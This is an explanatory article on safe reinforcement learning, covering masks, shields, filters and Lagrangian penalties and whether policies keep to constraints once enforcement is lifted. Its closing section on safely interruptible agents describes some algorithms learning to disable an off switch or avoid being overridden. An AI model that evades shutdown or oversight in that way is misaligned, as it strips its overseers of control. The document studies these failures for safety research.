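# What reinforcement-learning policies internalize under shields, action masks and Lagrangian penalties

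## Constraints, enforcement and what it means to internalize a limit

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step the program receives a description of its situation (the state) and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The policy, written π, is the learned rule that gives each action a probability in each state. In most current work it is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights so that actions followed by high reward become more probable. This happens even when the program earns the reward unacceptably, for example by swinging a robot arm through a space where somebody is standing. Safe reinforcement learning is largely a collection of methods for limiting such behavior.

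Engineers impose a constraint in two main ways. They can stop forbidden actions from taking effect, or allow them and subtract a penalty from the reward. Either approach can keep a system within its limit during training, but staying within it doesn't show what the policy itself has learned. That matters in practice once somebody removes the block, changes the penalty, or moves the policy to an environment where violations earn more reward.

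### Reward, cost and budget

The return of a run is its total reward, with later rewards counting for less: a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay. Averaged over many runs, this gives the expected return

J_R(π) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ].

To state a limit, the designer adds a second number to each step, the cost, which might be 1 for every entry into a forbidden area and 0 otherwise. Totalling costs in the same way gives J_C(π). A constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP, is then the problem

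maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where the budget d is the largest expected total cost the constraint allows. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, an early attempt to train neural networks under such limits, use this formulation with any number of costs, each with its own budget. They point out that linear programming already solves the problem exactly when the states and actions are finite and the model is known. Learning methods are for everything else.

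### A delivery robot with three routes

For example, a delivery robot might choose one route per trip and be allowed to cross a forbidden zone at most 0.25 times per trip on average.

| Route | Reward | Cost (crossings) |
|---|---|---|
| F, through the forbidden zone | 10 | 1 |
| A, around it | 6 | 0 |
| B, a longer way around | 3 | 0 |

Always taking F earns 10 points per trip but incurs four times the permitted cost, while always taking A earns 6 and incurs no cost. Each trip switched from A to F gains 4 points, so the best permitted policy takes F as often as the limit allows, which is a quarter of the time, and takes A otherwise. Its average is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7 points per trip. It never takes B, because B earns less than A and doesn't reduce the cost.

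So the best policy here has to randomize, which is typical of constrained MDPs. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning it picks one fixed action in each state. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints, some optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a deterministic one, which is consistent with the robot's one constraint and one extra route.

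The right mix can also depend on where runs begin. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), works through a problem with two states, left and right. Moving from left to right earns +1 in reward but −1 on a second score, which must average at least zero; starting on the right earns +1 on both. If three quarters of runs start on the left and only the first step counts, the best policy stays on the left with probability 2/3, and the second score averages exactly zero. If nine tenths of runs start on the left instead, the same policy averages −0.2 on the second score and breaks the limit. Whether a policy satisfies an expected-cost budget therefore depends on both the policy and the situations it encounters.

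A budget on an average also permits bad individual runs. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a stricter version, in which the total cost of a run must stay under the threshold with probability 1. If the robot has to meet the same 0.25 threshold on every trip, F is ruled out entirely, since one crossing already costs 1, and the best return falls from 7 to 6. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that some failures call for this categorical limit, and describes its version as the limiting case of a constrained MDP whose budget is exactly zero.

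### Masks, shields, filters and prices

An action mask is a list of forbidden actions for the current state. The policy network gives each action a raw score (a logit), and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Before that conversion, the mask replaces the scores of forbidden actions with a huge negative number, so their probabilities become practically zero and the others rise to make up the difference. If the robot's network gives F, A and B probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking F leaves A with 0.6 and B with 0.4.

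An action mask requires a list of allowed actions, which sometimes comes from the rules of a game. A shield computes its own list from a model of the environment and a formal safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed two positions for a shield. A shield placed before the policy's choice gives the policy a list of safe actions, which in practice is a mask. A shield placed after the choice replaces any unsafe action the policy proposes with a safe one. In both positions, the shield should interfere as little as possible. Its computation has to cover much more than the next step. A car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge, so the shield has to exclude every state from which going over is unavoidable.

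The strictness of the guarantee depends on the model. A shield can treat the environment as an opponent and allow only actions that stay safe whatever happens. That may leave a drone in gusty wind with no allowed action, so many shields use a risk threshold instead. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of reaching an unsafe state after taking it, assuming the safest possible behavior from then on. One example in the paper looks 15 steps ahead and allows a risk of 5%. When every action exceeds the threshold, the paper's shield placed before the choice permits the least risky ones. A shield placed after the choice needs a fallback action, which the user picks. For the robot, the fallback could be A or B, a difference of 3 points on every trip where the shield steps in.

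A risk threshold on single actions does not limit the total risk a policy accumulates. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the overall limit tolerates one use of a risky action B. A shield that allows an action whenever the policy could stay within the limit by behaving safely afterwards will allow B at every step, so a policy that takes B every time will break the limit.

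Safety filters do the same job for continuous actions such as steering angles or motor torques. If the policy proposes a turn of 30 degrees and the sharpest safe turn is 20, the filter passes 20. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) calls this action projection and distinguishes it from replacement, where the substitute may be unrelated to the proposed action. Oh and colleagues define a perfect filter as one that always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that was already safe. Each change a shield or filter makes to a proposed action is an intervention.

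A Lagrangian penalty leaves every action available. Training maximizes reward minus λ times cost, where λ rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. For any fixed λ, this is ordinary reinforcement learning on an altered reward, so any ordinary algorithm will work, as *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. But no fixed λ makes the right policy the only optimal one for the robot. F scores higher than A on every trip when λ is below 4, and A scores higher when λ is above 4. At exactly 4, both score 6, and so does every mixture of them, including the policy that crosses the zone every time. *ReLOAD* (2023) and *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) both discuss this problem as the "scalarization fallacy". *ReLOAD* adds an exception for extreme budgets. In the robot's case, when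 d is 0 or 1, a single route is best, and a suitable λ makes it the only optimal one.

Krasowski and colleagues class penalty methods as soft constraints, which let the policy try any action and usually make its behavior safer, but without a formal guarantee. Blocking gives a hard guarantee but requires a trustworthy model of the safety-relevant parts of the environment. An intervention penalty combines the two by lowering the reward when the shield or filter blocks an unsafe action.

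Hard and soft methods are easy to compare wrongly here because they enforce different limits. Masking F holds the robot to zero crossings and a return of 6, while a successful Lagrangian method holds it to 0.25 crossings and a return of 7. The extra point comes from the looser limit, so it doesn't show which method taught the policy more.

### Three meanings of "internalized"

In the weakest sense, a policy has internalized a constraint if it still complies when nothing enforces it. We can test this by freezing the policy (stopping its training), switching off the mask, shield or filter, and checking for violations over many trips. The test needs many trips because a budget of 0.25 crossings per trip limits the average, so a single crossing doesn't violate it. A policy exactly on budget will average 25 crossings in 100 trips, and chance will typically move that count by about four in either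 direction.

Good behavior under enforcement does not show whether a policy has internalized a limit. If a shield checks the robot's choice and uses A as the fallback, a policy that proposes F on every trip travels by A and earns 6, and so does a policy that proposes A. Their executed actions and rewards are identical, but without the shield the first would take F on every trip and the second would take A. The optimality theorem of Oh and colleagues applies to a policy run through the same filter it trained with, not to the policy alone. Two other recent systems rely on the same pairing. *FAITH* (2026) trains a policy through a filter with no safety term in the task reward, and keeps the filter at deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes policies that learn to "cooperate with the filter", meaning they avoid unnecessary overrides, and treats keeping the same filter in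 place as critical.

A low intervention rate is some evidence about what the policy proposes, but only in states the filter allowed the policy to reach. Without the filter, one unsafe action can lead to a state the policy never saw in training, and the intervention record contains no evidence about what happens next.

Cao and Borrelli (2026) write in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* that a policy trained behind a shield does not inherit the shield's guarantee. Their method, which learns from demonstrations rather than reward, repeatedly pulls the network's actions toward the safe set during training and then runs the network by itself. On a racing task, this cut the share of episodes with a violation from 15% under plain imitation to 1%, with nothing enforcing the limit during the test.

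A stronger meaning is that the policy keeps complying when violating the limit brings a higher reward. If the reward for route F rises to 20, a frozen policy that cannot observe the rewards will still give the same probabilities for the same inputs, so watching it cannot test this kind of compliance. One workable test is to train a policy that takes the rewards as inputs and then show it rewards outside the range it trained on. Another is to resume training with the enforcement off and the higher reward in place, and to measure how soon the crossings exceed the budget. The second test measures how well the compliance survives further learning, which may be what a developer who plans to fine-tune the policy needs to know.

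Finally, "internalized" can mean that the policy represents the limit and uses it to choose actions. A robot that takes route A out of fixed habit and one that takes it because route F crosses the zone behave the same on the original map. Moving the zone from route F to route A would distinguish them, provided the policy's inputs show the new boundary. Researchers can also look for a signal in the network that tracks the zone, alter it, and see whether the robot changes route. Finding the signal alone doesn't show that the policy uses it to respect the limit, because a policy could also use it to cross the zone faster.

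These meanings can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. The robot with a fixed habit may keep complying however the payoffs change, yet not represent the limit at all. A robot that does represent the limit may weigh it against reward and start crossing when the reward for F is 20. Most published experiments test only whether a policy complies when enforcement is off, so a claim that a method "internalizes" constraints usually rests on that evidence alone.

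### Useless actions and profitable ones

The experiments also differ from the cases people tend to care about in the kind of action the rule forbids. Much of the evidence on masks comes from games, where the mask removes illegal moves. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) train policies to harvest resources in a small strategy game. Each command must name a map square holding a unit that can act, and on their largest map usually only 2 of the 576 squares hold one. The game discards any command to an empty square, so the mask saves a great deal of fruitless exploration but never blocks an action that would earn a reward.

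Unlike an illegal move, taking route F would earn the robot more reward, and most safety rules also forbid something the reward favors. Alshiekh and colleagues mention cars that must learn to arrive quickly but never run a red light or exceed the speed limit, and a car could earn more reward by breaking those rules. For the robot, the equivalent of an illegal move would be an order to drive through a wall, which would leave it where it is and lose time. If the mask is removed and training resumes, the policy will learn from the reward to avoid the wall, but it will also learn to take F.

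The game results are therefore better evidence that masking fails to teach avoidance than that it succeeds. If a policy trained under a mask still avoids illegal moves once the mask is gone, that is only weak evidence that it would avoid F, because it had nothing to gain from the illegal moves. If it starts making them, the mask evidently taught it little avoidance, and there is no obvious reason to expect more where the forbidden action increases reward. Even then, the rate of illegal moves does not predict the rate of crossings. The game policy's training never rewarded anything resembling an illegal move, whereas F may share much of what makes A attractive, such as a short path to the customer.

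Penalties don't carry over any better. Huang and Ontañón tried deducting 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action as alternatives to masking. If an action earns nothing, even a deduction of 0.01 makes it a net loss. But route F earns 10 and route A earns 6, so the same deduction leaves F worth 9.99. The deduction would have to be at least 4 for F to stop being the better choice on every trip.

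## How blocking an action changes what training teaches

Whether a policy takes a forbidden action once the block is removed depends on how training changed that action's score. A mask mostly leaves the score unchanged. A shield that replaces the action with another can lower the score, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on the substitute and on which action the programmer stores as training data.

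### One update under a mask

Much of the work on masks uses policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network's weights in the direction that raises expected return. Softmax turns the network's logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. For a single decision, the program draws an action, runs it, records the return, and changes each logit in proportion to the return times a gradient. The gradient is 1 − p for the action drawn and −p for every other action, where p is the probability of the action in question. A positive return therefore raises the logit of the action drawn and lowers all the others, including those of actions the program has never tried.

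Huang and Ontañón consider a case with four actions, equal logits and a reward that is always +1. Each action has probability 0.25, so drawing the first gives a gradient of (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) with respect to the logits. If a mask removes the third action, the other three rise to 0.33, and drawing the first gives (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33). The third entry is zero because the mask replaces the network's logit with a constant before the softmax, so a small change to that logit would not affect the probabilities.

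Huang and Ontañón prove that this update is still a policy gradient, even though the mask alters the probabilities from outside the network. In any state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy is a differentiable function of the network's weights, which is all the standard policy gradient theorem requires. The update is therefore the true gradient of the masked policy's return.

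The proof applies to the network and the mask together. The masked policy earns the same return whatever logit the network gives the blocked third action, so the gradient of the return with respect to that logit is zero. Masked training improves behavior under the mask, but the theorem doesn't cover the probabilities the network would give without it.

The same holds for a shield that restricts the available actions before the policy chooses. In Shperberg, Liu and Stone's *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022), a default policy takes over when no action is safe. The default policy's choices don't depend on the trained weights, so its steps contribute no gradient of their own.

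An incomplete implementation of masking, which Huang and Ontañón call naive masking, samples actions from the masked probabilities but computes the gradient from the unmasked ones. In their example, the gradient is again (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), so the third action's logit falls even though the program could not have sampled it.

Whether this update teaches the policy to avoid a masked action depends on the return. Each draw changes the masked action's logit by minus that action's probability times the return, so a negative return from an *allowed* action raises it. Many implementations, including Huang and Ontañón's, first subtract an average from the returns, so the upward and downward changes largely cancel. In their experiments, naive masking mainly caused instability. The policy changed far more between updates than under proper masking, and on the largest map it took 49% of the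 training steps to solve the task, compared with 18% under proper masking. Final scores were still good, and on the smallest map the naive version scored 59.6, compared with 40 for proper masking, because its policy learned to cross the map for extra resources.

### Lifting the mask from the delivery robot

Suppose the delivery robot starts with all three logits at 0, and a mask removes route F. It takes A and B half the time each and averages 4.5 points. When it draws A, the return is 1.5 above average. With a step size of 0.1, A's logit rises by 0.1 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.075 and B's falls by the same amount. Drawing B, which earns 1.5 below average, produces exactly the same change. After many trips, say that A has reached +2 and B has reached −2. F's logit is still 0. If the operator now lifts the mask, the probability of F is

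e⁰ / (e⁰ + e² + e⁻²) = 1 / 8.52 ≈ 12%.

If F's logit had started at 3, the same training would have left it at 3.

| | F starts at 0 | F starts at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| F before training, without the mask | 33% | 91% |
| A after training, with the mask | 98% | 98% |
| F after training, without the mask | 12% | 73% |

Both columns describe the same training run, with identical trips, rewards and updates, so you could not tell the two robots apart from the training log. Without their masks, however, the first robot stays within a budget of 0.25 crossings per trip, while the second makes nearly three times that many. If each robot always takes the route with the highest logit, the first never crosses the zone and the second always does.

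Even the first robot has not learned to avoid F. F's probability fell from 33% to 12% only because A's logit rose. Training A to +4 and B to −4 would bring F below 2%. If A and B had earned the same reward, neither logit would have moved on average, and F's probability would still have been 33% once it was unblocked. The drop therefore reflects how far training has separated the logits of the allowed routes. F is also more than seven times as likely as B, although B is permitted.

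A starting logit of 3 could come from training before anyone closed the zone, or from imitating drivers who cut through it. A network with fresh random weights usually starts with roughly equal logits, like the first robot's. An already capable policy that is then given a mask will probably be closer to the second robot. Huang and Ontañón found that policies trained from scratch kept some useful behavior without their masks, and this difference is one reason to be careful about extending their finding to already capable policies.

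Methods that learn values have a similar gap. Deep Q-networks (DQN), for example, estimate the total future reward of each action and normally take the action with the highest estimate. The masked version that Krasowski and colleagues describe uses only allowed actions, both when choosing an action and when estimating the next state's value, so the robot never gets data on F. If every estimate starts at 10, an optimistic setting that encourages exploration, A settles at 6 and B at 3 while F stays at 10, and the robot takes F on its first trip without the mask. If every estimate starts at 0, it takes A.

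Continuous actions can't be masked one by one, so Krasowski and colleagues propose scaling the whole range of actions to fit the safe range. If a car can steer 45 degrees either way but only 20 is safe, the mask multiplies every command by 20/45, so a network output of 30 becomes a turn of about 13 degrees. Training fits the policy's outputs to this scaling. If the mask is then removed, an output of 30 produces an unsafe 30-degree turn where the policy had learned to make a 13-degree one.

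### What shared weights do to a masked score

The robot's logits have so far been separate numbers that change one at a time. In a neural network, the final layer computes each logit from a list of features that describe the current state:

z_F(s) = φ(s) · w_F

Here φ(s) is the feature list for state s, and w_F is the set of weights for action F, which the network uses in every state. A mask stops updates to w_F from states where F is forbidden, but updates from any states where F is allowed still change F's logit everywhere, including where F is forbidden.

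If the forbidden zone closes by day and opens at night, and F earns 10 points on night trips, training on those trips raises w_F. This also changes F's daytime logit, by an amount that depends on the overlap between the two feature lists, φ(day) · φ(night). If both lists have length 1 and their overlap is 0.8, updates to w_F that raise the night logit by 5 also raise the day logit by 4. With A at +2 and B at −2 by day, lifting the daytime mask would then give F a probability of about 88%, even though the robot never drove through the zone by day and all its logits started equal. Training on A and B can also raise or lower F's daytime logit, because it changes the features.

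*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) studies the same coupling in training without masks, where it causes a different problem. One test environment is Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. The action "descend" works only when the player is on a downward staircase and has killed at least eight monsters on that floor. Otherwise it does nothing and wastes a step. Unmasked training therefore lowers the action's logit in the states the policy has visited, and because the weights are shared, the logit also falls at staircases the policy hasn't reached. The paper calls this valid action suppression.

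Their theorem concerns an action a and a state s* where a is valid but which the policy has not yet visited. It assumes that the features are fixed and that all n actions start with probability 1/n at s*. It also needs two conditions:

- In every visited state, a is invalid and worth strictly less than the best valid action.
- The features of s* overlap positively with a weighted average of the features of visited states. Each state's weight, c(s), is the probability of a there times how far a falls below the policy's average result.

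Each update with step size η then lowers the logit of a at s* by

κ = η φ(s*) · E[c(s) φ(s)].

If these decreases add up to K after T updates, the probability of a at s* is at most e^(−K)/n.

In the proof, the changes to all the logits in a state sum to zero, so their average stays fixed. Because the exponential function is convex, the softmax denominator cannot shrink when logits that start equal spread out around that average. The numerator for action a is multiplied by e^(−K).

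Zabounidis and colleagues call this exponential suppression, which is right in terms of K but can mislead about training time. The weight c(s) contains the probability of a in the visited states, so each update has less effect as the action becomes rarer there. In the simplest case, where the visited states and s* look alike, the probability falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of updates. This is slower than exponential decay but still harmful when the policy needs the action.

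A common remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the choice of actions random. With this bonus, the theorem gives a lower bound on the probability of exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ))), where r_max is the largest reward, β is the size of the bonus and γ is the discount factor. But for one of the networks in the experiments, which used β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 would make the bound e^(−10,000), which is effectively zero. The bonus may help more in practice than this bound guarantees.

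In the experiments, training without masks severely suppressed some actions even in states where they were valid. In Craftax, the probability of "descend" in such states fell from 1/43, about 2.3%, to below 0.01% within 50 million frames. It stayed under 1% for more than 100 million frames and recovered only once the policy was reaching staircases often enough to relearn the action's value. In MiniHack, a corridor game with 11 actions, "open door" fell from 9% to below 0.1%. Masked training kept both actions at roughly 50% to 100% where they were valid. By the end of training, the difference in return was modest. The network with the best Craftax scores reached 43.9 without masks and 45.6 with them.

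Without a mask or penalty, training would raise the logit of a profitable action such as route F rather than suppress it, and shared weights would spread that increase to states the robot hadn't visited.

In their paper's appendix, Zabounidis and colleagues measured the probability that a network trained only with masks gave to "descend" before the mask was applied, in states where the action was invalid. It rose from 2.3% at the start to about 30% to 50%. The masked states contributed no gradient to that action's logit, so the rise most likely came from training in staircase states, by the same mechanism as the robot's night trips. The network's features made this kind of spillover possible, since those from valid and invalid states had a correlation of roughly 0.75 to 0.85 in the same experiment.

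The proposed fix is to have the network also predict the valid actions in each state during masked training. This lowered both the correlation and the hidden probability of "descend" in states where it is invalid. The predictions can then replace the true mask when it isn't available. With its best predictor, the strongest network scored 43.2 on Craftax using predicted masks and 48.8 using true ones.

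Networks trained only with masks scored −0.9 when predicted masks replaced the true ones. These networks had not been trained to predict masks, so the predicted masks were arbitrary. Zabounidis and colleagues present the score as a collapse when the true masks are removed, but the test doesn't measure what such a policy does with no mask.

### Proposed and executed actions

A shield that acts after the policy chooses can replace the proposed action with a different one. The reward and next state always come from the executed action, but the programmer can record either action in the training data.

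Suppose the robot proposes F, A and B a third of the time each, and the shield replaces F. If the training data contains the proposed action rather than the executed one, training credits F with the reward from the action that replaced it.

| Substitute for F | Reward recorded for F | Average reward | Initial effect on F's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | rises |
| B | 3 | 4 | falls |
| A or B at random | 4.5 | 4.5 | no change on average |

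With A as the fallback, F and A earn the same reward, so their logits rise together while B's falls. The robot ends up proposing A and F about half the time each, and without the shield it would cross the zone on about half its trips. Training therefore rewards the robot for proposing the forbidden route instead of teaching it to avoid that route. With B as the fallback, F earns the same as B, and training lowers both logits. With random replacement, training is neutral toward F at first. As the robot comes to favor A, its average reward rises above the 4.5 that F earns on average, so training starts to lower F's logit.

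Krasowski and colleagues formalize action replacement as a change to the decision problem, in which an unsafe proposal has the rewards and next states of its substitute. Within that changed problem, a record of the proposed action is accurate and the ordinary update is correct, but the update does not teach the policy to distinguish F from A when A is the fallback.

If the training record contains the executed action, a trip on which the shield replaced F with A counts as evidence about A, and F gets no credit. But an on-policy method, which learns only from its current policy's choices, assumes that the policy drew the recorded action from its own probabilities, when here the shield picked it. This is the same mismatch as in naive masking, and when the program subtracts the average return, the updates to F's logit again cancel on average.

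With a shield that replaces F with A, the robot that starts with F at 3 initially proposes F on 91% of trips and takes A on all of them. Training raises A and lowers B, as it did under the mask. Once A reaches +2 and B reaches −2, the robot proposes B on only 0.5% of trips, so nearly every recorded trip has A earning 6. Almost every return then equals the average, so the updates shrink toward zero while the robot still proposes F on 73% of trips.

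Off-policy methods can learn from actions that another policy chose, so records of executed actions suit them better. But these records contain no examples of F being executed or even proposed, so its estimated value depends on its starting value and on how the network generalizes from other actions.

A program can also store two records for each intervention, one for the executed action and one for the proposed action. According to Krasowski and colleagues, Alshiekh and colleagues trained the agent on the executed action in the original shielding paper and suggested using both records for extra information. In Krasowski and colleagues' version, the record of the proposed action includes a penalty, so training on both records gives the agent an explicit signal against unsafe proposals.

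Safety filters add another problem because they can replace different proposed actions with the same one. If the sharpest safe turn is 20 degrees, the filter reduces proposals of 25, 30 and 45 degrees to 20. If training records the proposed action, all three proposals earn the same reward, so the policy does not learn to move back toward 20 degrees. Recording the executed action instead credits the 20-degree turn, but introduces the on-policy mismatch.

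### The quadrotor benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared these choices on two control tasks. In the harder one, a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane must hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They trained five algorithms with ten random seeds each, then ran the trained policies for 30 episodes with the safety mechanism still on. The table gives the share of steps on which the shield replaced the proposed action with a random safe one. PPO, which Huang and Ontañón also used, is on-policy, while TD3 and SAC are off-policy.

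| Algorithm | Proposed action recorded | Executed action recorded | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | 23% | 86% | 41% |
| PPO, discrete actions | 2% | 82% | 32% |
| TD3 | 12% | 7% | 6% |
| SAC | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Recording the executed action made PPO rely heavily on the shield. It also lowered the average reward, which with discrete actions was −0.42, compared with −0.13 when recording the proposed action. TD3 did slightly better with executed actions, and SAC performed about the same either way. Krasowski and colleagues advise using executed actions only with off-policy methods. Their first recommendation is to record the proposed action and penalize each intervention, which gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions on average across all five algorithms.

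The benchmark also gives some support to the lesson from the robot example about good fallbacks. Krasowski and colleagues tested both random replacement and a fail-safe controller, which always substitutes an action designed to keep the drone in its safe region. When the record contained the proposed action, the fail-safe controller replaced discrete PPO's actions on 41% of steps, compared with only 2% for random replacement. For SAC the figures were 17% and 5%. An unsafe proposal does the policy little harm when the substitute is competent. But TD3 showed the opposite pattern, with 5% for the fail-safe controller and 12% for random replacement, and continuous PPO showed no clear difference.

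Projection needed more interventions than random replacement in all four cases when the record contained the proposed action. The gap was largest for SAC, at 52% against 5%. One would expect this pattern if every proposal beyond the limit earns the same reward, but Krasowski and colleagues point to another cause. Projection puts the drone at the edge of its safe region, where fewer safe actions remain on the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave it with very few.

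Recording the executed action helped under projection and hurt under replacement, on average across the five algorithms. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that projection changes actions less, so the policy might have chosen the executed action itself. For continuous PPO, though, recording the executed action hurt under projection too, with interventions on 68% of steps when it was recorded and 47% when it was not.

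The safety mechanism stayed on in all of these runs, and the hovering task rewards the drone for staying near a point well inside the safe region. A policy can therefore have a low intervention rate because it flies well, without learning anything about where the limit is. Discrete PPO trained without protection had no violations in its test episodes. Its average reward was −0.11, slightly better than the −0.13 it reached when blocked actions were replaced with random ones and training recorded the action the policy had proposed.

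## Which learning algorithms take account of being overridden

Overrides can reduce a policy's reward, and training may then teach the policy to avoid them. If a shield keeps sending a delivery robot the long way around, the robot might learn to stay away from places where the shield is active, or to switch the shield off if it can. Only some learning algorithms produce this behavior. The choice of algorithm also affects what the policy does after somebody removes the override.

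### Safely interruptible agents

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or, for a larger reward, fetch boxes from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The interrupted trips earn nothing, so the robot may learn to stay indoors even though fetching is the more important job. A robot that can reach its own off button might learn to disable it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), links the work to corrigibility, which roughly means that an agent accepts correction.

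Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy instead of an event in the environment. In state s, a separate interruption policy takes over with probability θ·I(s), where I(s) depends on the state and θ caps this probability and rises toward 1 during training. They call an algorithm safely interruptible if the policy it learns approaches the one that would be best with no further interruptions.

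"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning can still learn the policy that would be optimal without interruptions, but that standard Sarsa can't. Both algorithms keep a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After every step, they move one entry toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. Q-learning takes that value from the highest entry in the next state, while Sarsa takes it from the entry for the next action actually taken. If an interruption forces an action with a low value, Sarsa therefore lowers its estimate for the action before it.

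In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, a route earns 1 point per step but passes through a state where an interruption forfeits the point. An alternative earns 0.9 per step and never leads to an interruption. With a discount factor of 0.5, the route is worth 2 without interruptions, but less than 1.75 if they occur at least half the time. The alternative is worth 1.8, so Sarsa learns to choose it, while Q-learning still chooses the route. Orseau and Armstrong propose a fix called Safe Sarsa, which updates the table using a next action sampled from the agent's own policy, even if an interruption forced a different one.

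### The modified-action MDP

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this to almost any kind of override. Their modified-action MDP adds a function P_A(a | π, s) to an ordinary MDP. This function gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the policy is π. Without an override, it equals π(a | s). The function can depend on the whole policy, so it covers masks, shields, faulty motors and a supervisor who inspects the network before letting it act.

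Suppose the delivery robot has a leaky shield that catches nine out of ten proposals of F and substitutes B. Then

P_A(F) = 0.1 π(F), P_A(A) = π(A), P_A(B) = π(B) + 0.9 π(F).

Proposing F now earns 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 points on average, less than the 6 points for A. Suppose also that the robot can decline the delivery and do another job for 5 points, with no shield involved.

In an ordinary MDP, several ways of defining the best policy agree. Langlois and Everitt show that they come apart under an override:

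- **Reward maximization** looks for the policy with the highest average return, override included. Evolution strategies work this way: they try out variations of a policy and move toward those that score well.
- **Bellman optimality** looks for a table of values in which each entry assumes the best possible action at every later step. Q-learning does this.
- **Virtual policy value** assumes that later actions will be the ones the policy proposes. Langlois and Everitt call the corresponding algorithm virtual Sarsa, and it makes the same change as Safe Sarsa.
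- **Empirical policy value** assumes that later actions will be the ones that survive the override, as in ordinary Sarsa, here called empirical Sarsa.

For the robot, ignoring discounting, they lead to three different policies.

| Algorithm | Job chosen | Route it proposes on a delivery | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | delivery | F | 3.7 |
| Empirical Sarsa | other job | F | 5 |
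| Evolution strategies | delivery | A | 6 |

Whenever the shield lets F through, the program records 10 points for it, so F has the highest entry in all three value tables. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa therefore value a delivery at 10 points. Empirical Sarsa accounts for the later override, so it values a delivery at 3.7 points and takes the other job. If somebody assigned it a delivery, it would still propose F, because it doesn't account for an override of the current action. Evolution strategies compare only the policies' totals, and the policy that accepts deliveries and proposes A has the highest total.

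*Discovering Agents* (2022), which reanalyzes the modified-action MDP with causal graphs, notes that ignoring the override is in general suboptimal, as it is for the robot that earns 3.7. Empirical Sarsa's equations sometimes have no solution. Langlois and Everitt construct a case in which the override acts only when the policy chooses one action with certainty. That action looks best unless the policy is certain to choose it, so no policy satisfies the equations.

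### Why the Bellman solution ignores the override

The Bellman optimality equation is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the state that follows once a has taken effect in s, and E averages over the possible next states. Neither π nor P_A appears in it. The reward and the next state depend on the executed action, whoever chose it, and the maximum runs over all actions, including those that a shield would stop. Adding an override changes none of these terms, so the solution is the same as in the MDP without one.

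The equation also has only one solution. Putting two different tables into the right-hand side shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its original size, but if both tables satisfied the equation, the gap would stay the same.

Q-learning estimates this solution from experience. Overrides change how often each state-action pair appears in the data, but not what follows it, provided the record names the executed action. With enough visits to every pair, the estimates converge to the values for the unmodified MDP. The robot's entries end up at 10 for F, 6 for A and 3 for B whether its shield overrides nine proposals in ten or none. Virtual Sarsa reaches the same table because its policy comes to choose the action with the highest entry in each state, and its equation then becomes the Bellman optimality equation.

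### Off-Switch and Whisky-Gold

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues designed two small environments that Langlois and Everitt later adapted. In Off-Switch, a robot must pass through a cell that has a 50% chance of freezing it for the rest of the episode. The robot loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Pressing a button disables the interruption but makes the path longer, and the designers want the robot not to press it. In Whisky-Gold, a flask of whisky worth 5 points is on the way to gold worth 50. Drinking the whisky makes most of the robot's later moves random, so the designers want the robot to walk around it.

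To make the task easier to learn, Langlois and Everitt used a smaller Whisky-Gold grid and biased the random moves away from the gold.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

The algorithms that learn to leave the off switch alone also learn to drink the whisky, for the same reason. Q-learning values each position as if the robot could always make the best move from there. Neither the interruption cell nor being drunk lowers this value, so the whisky is worth 5 extra points. Virtual Sarsa's Off-Switch result is the least stable. Within individual runs, the policy switched between pressing the button and ignoring it, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to the fixed learning rate they used in that environment.

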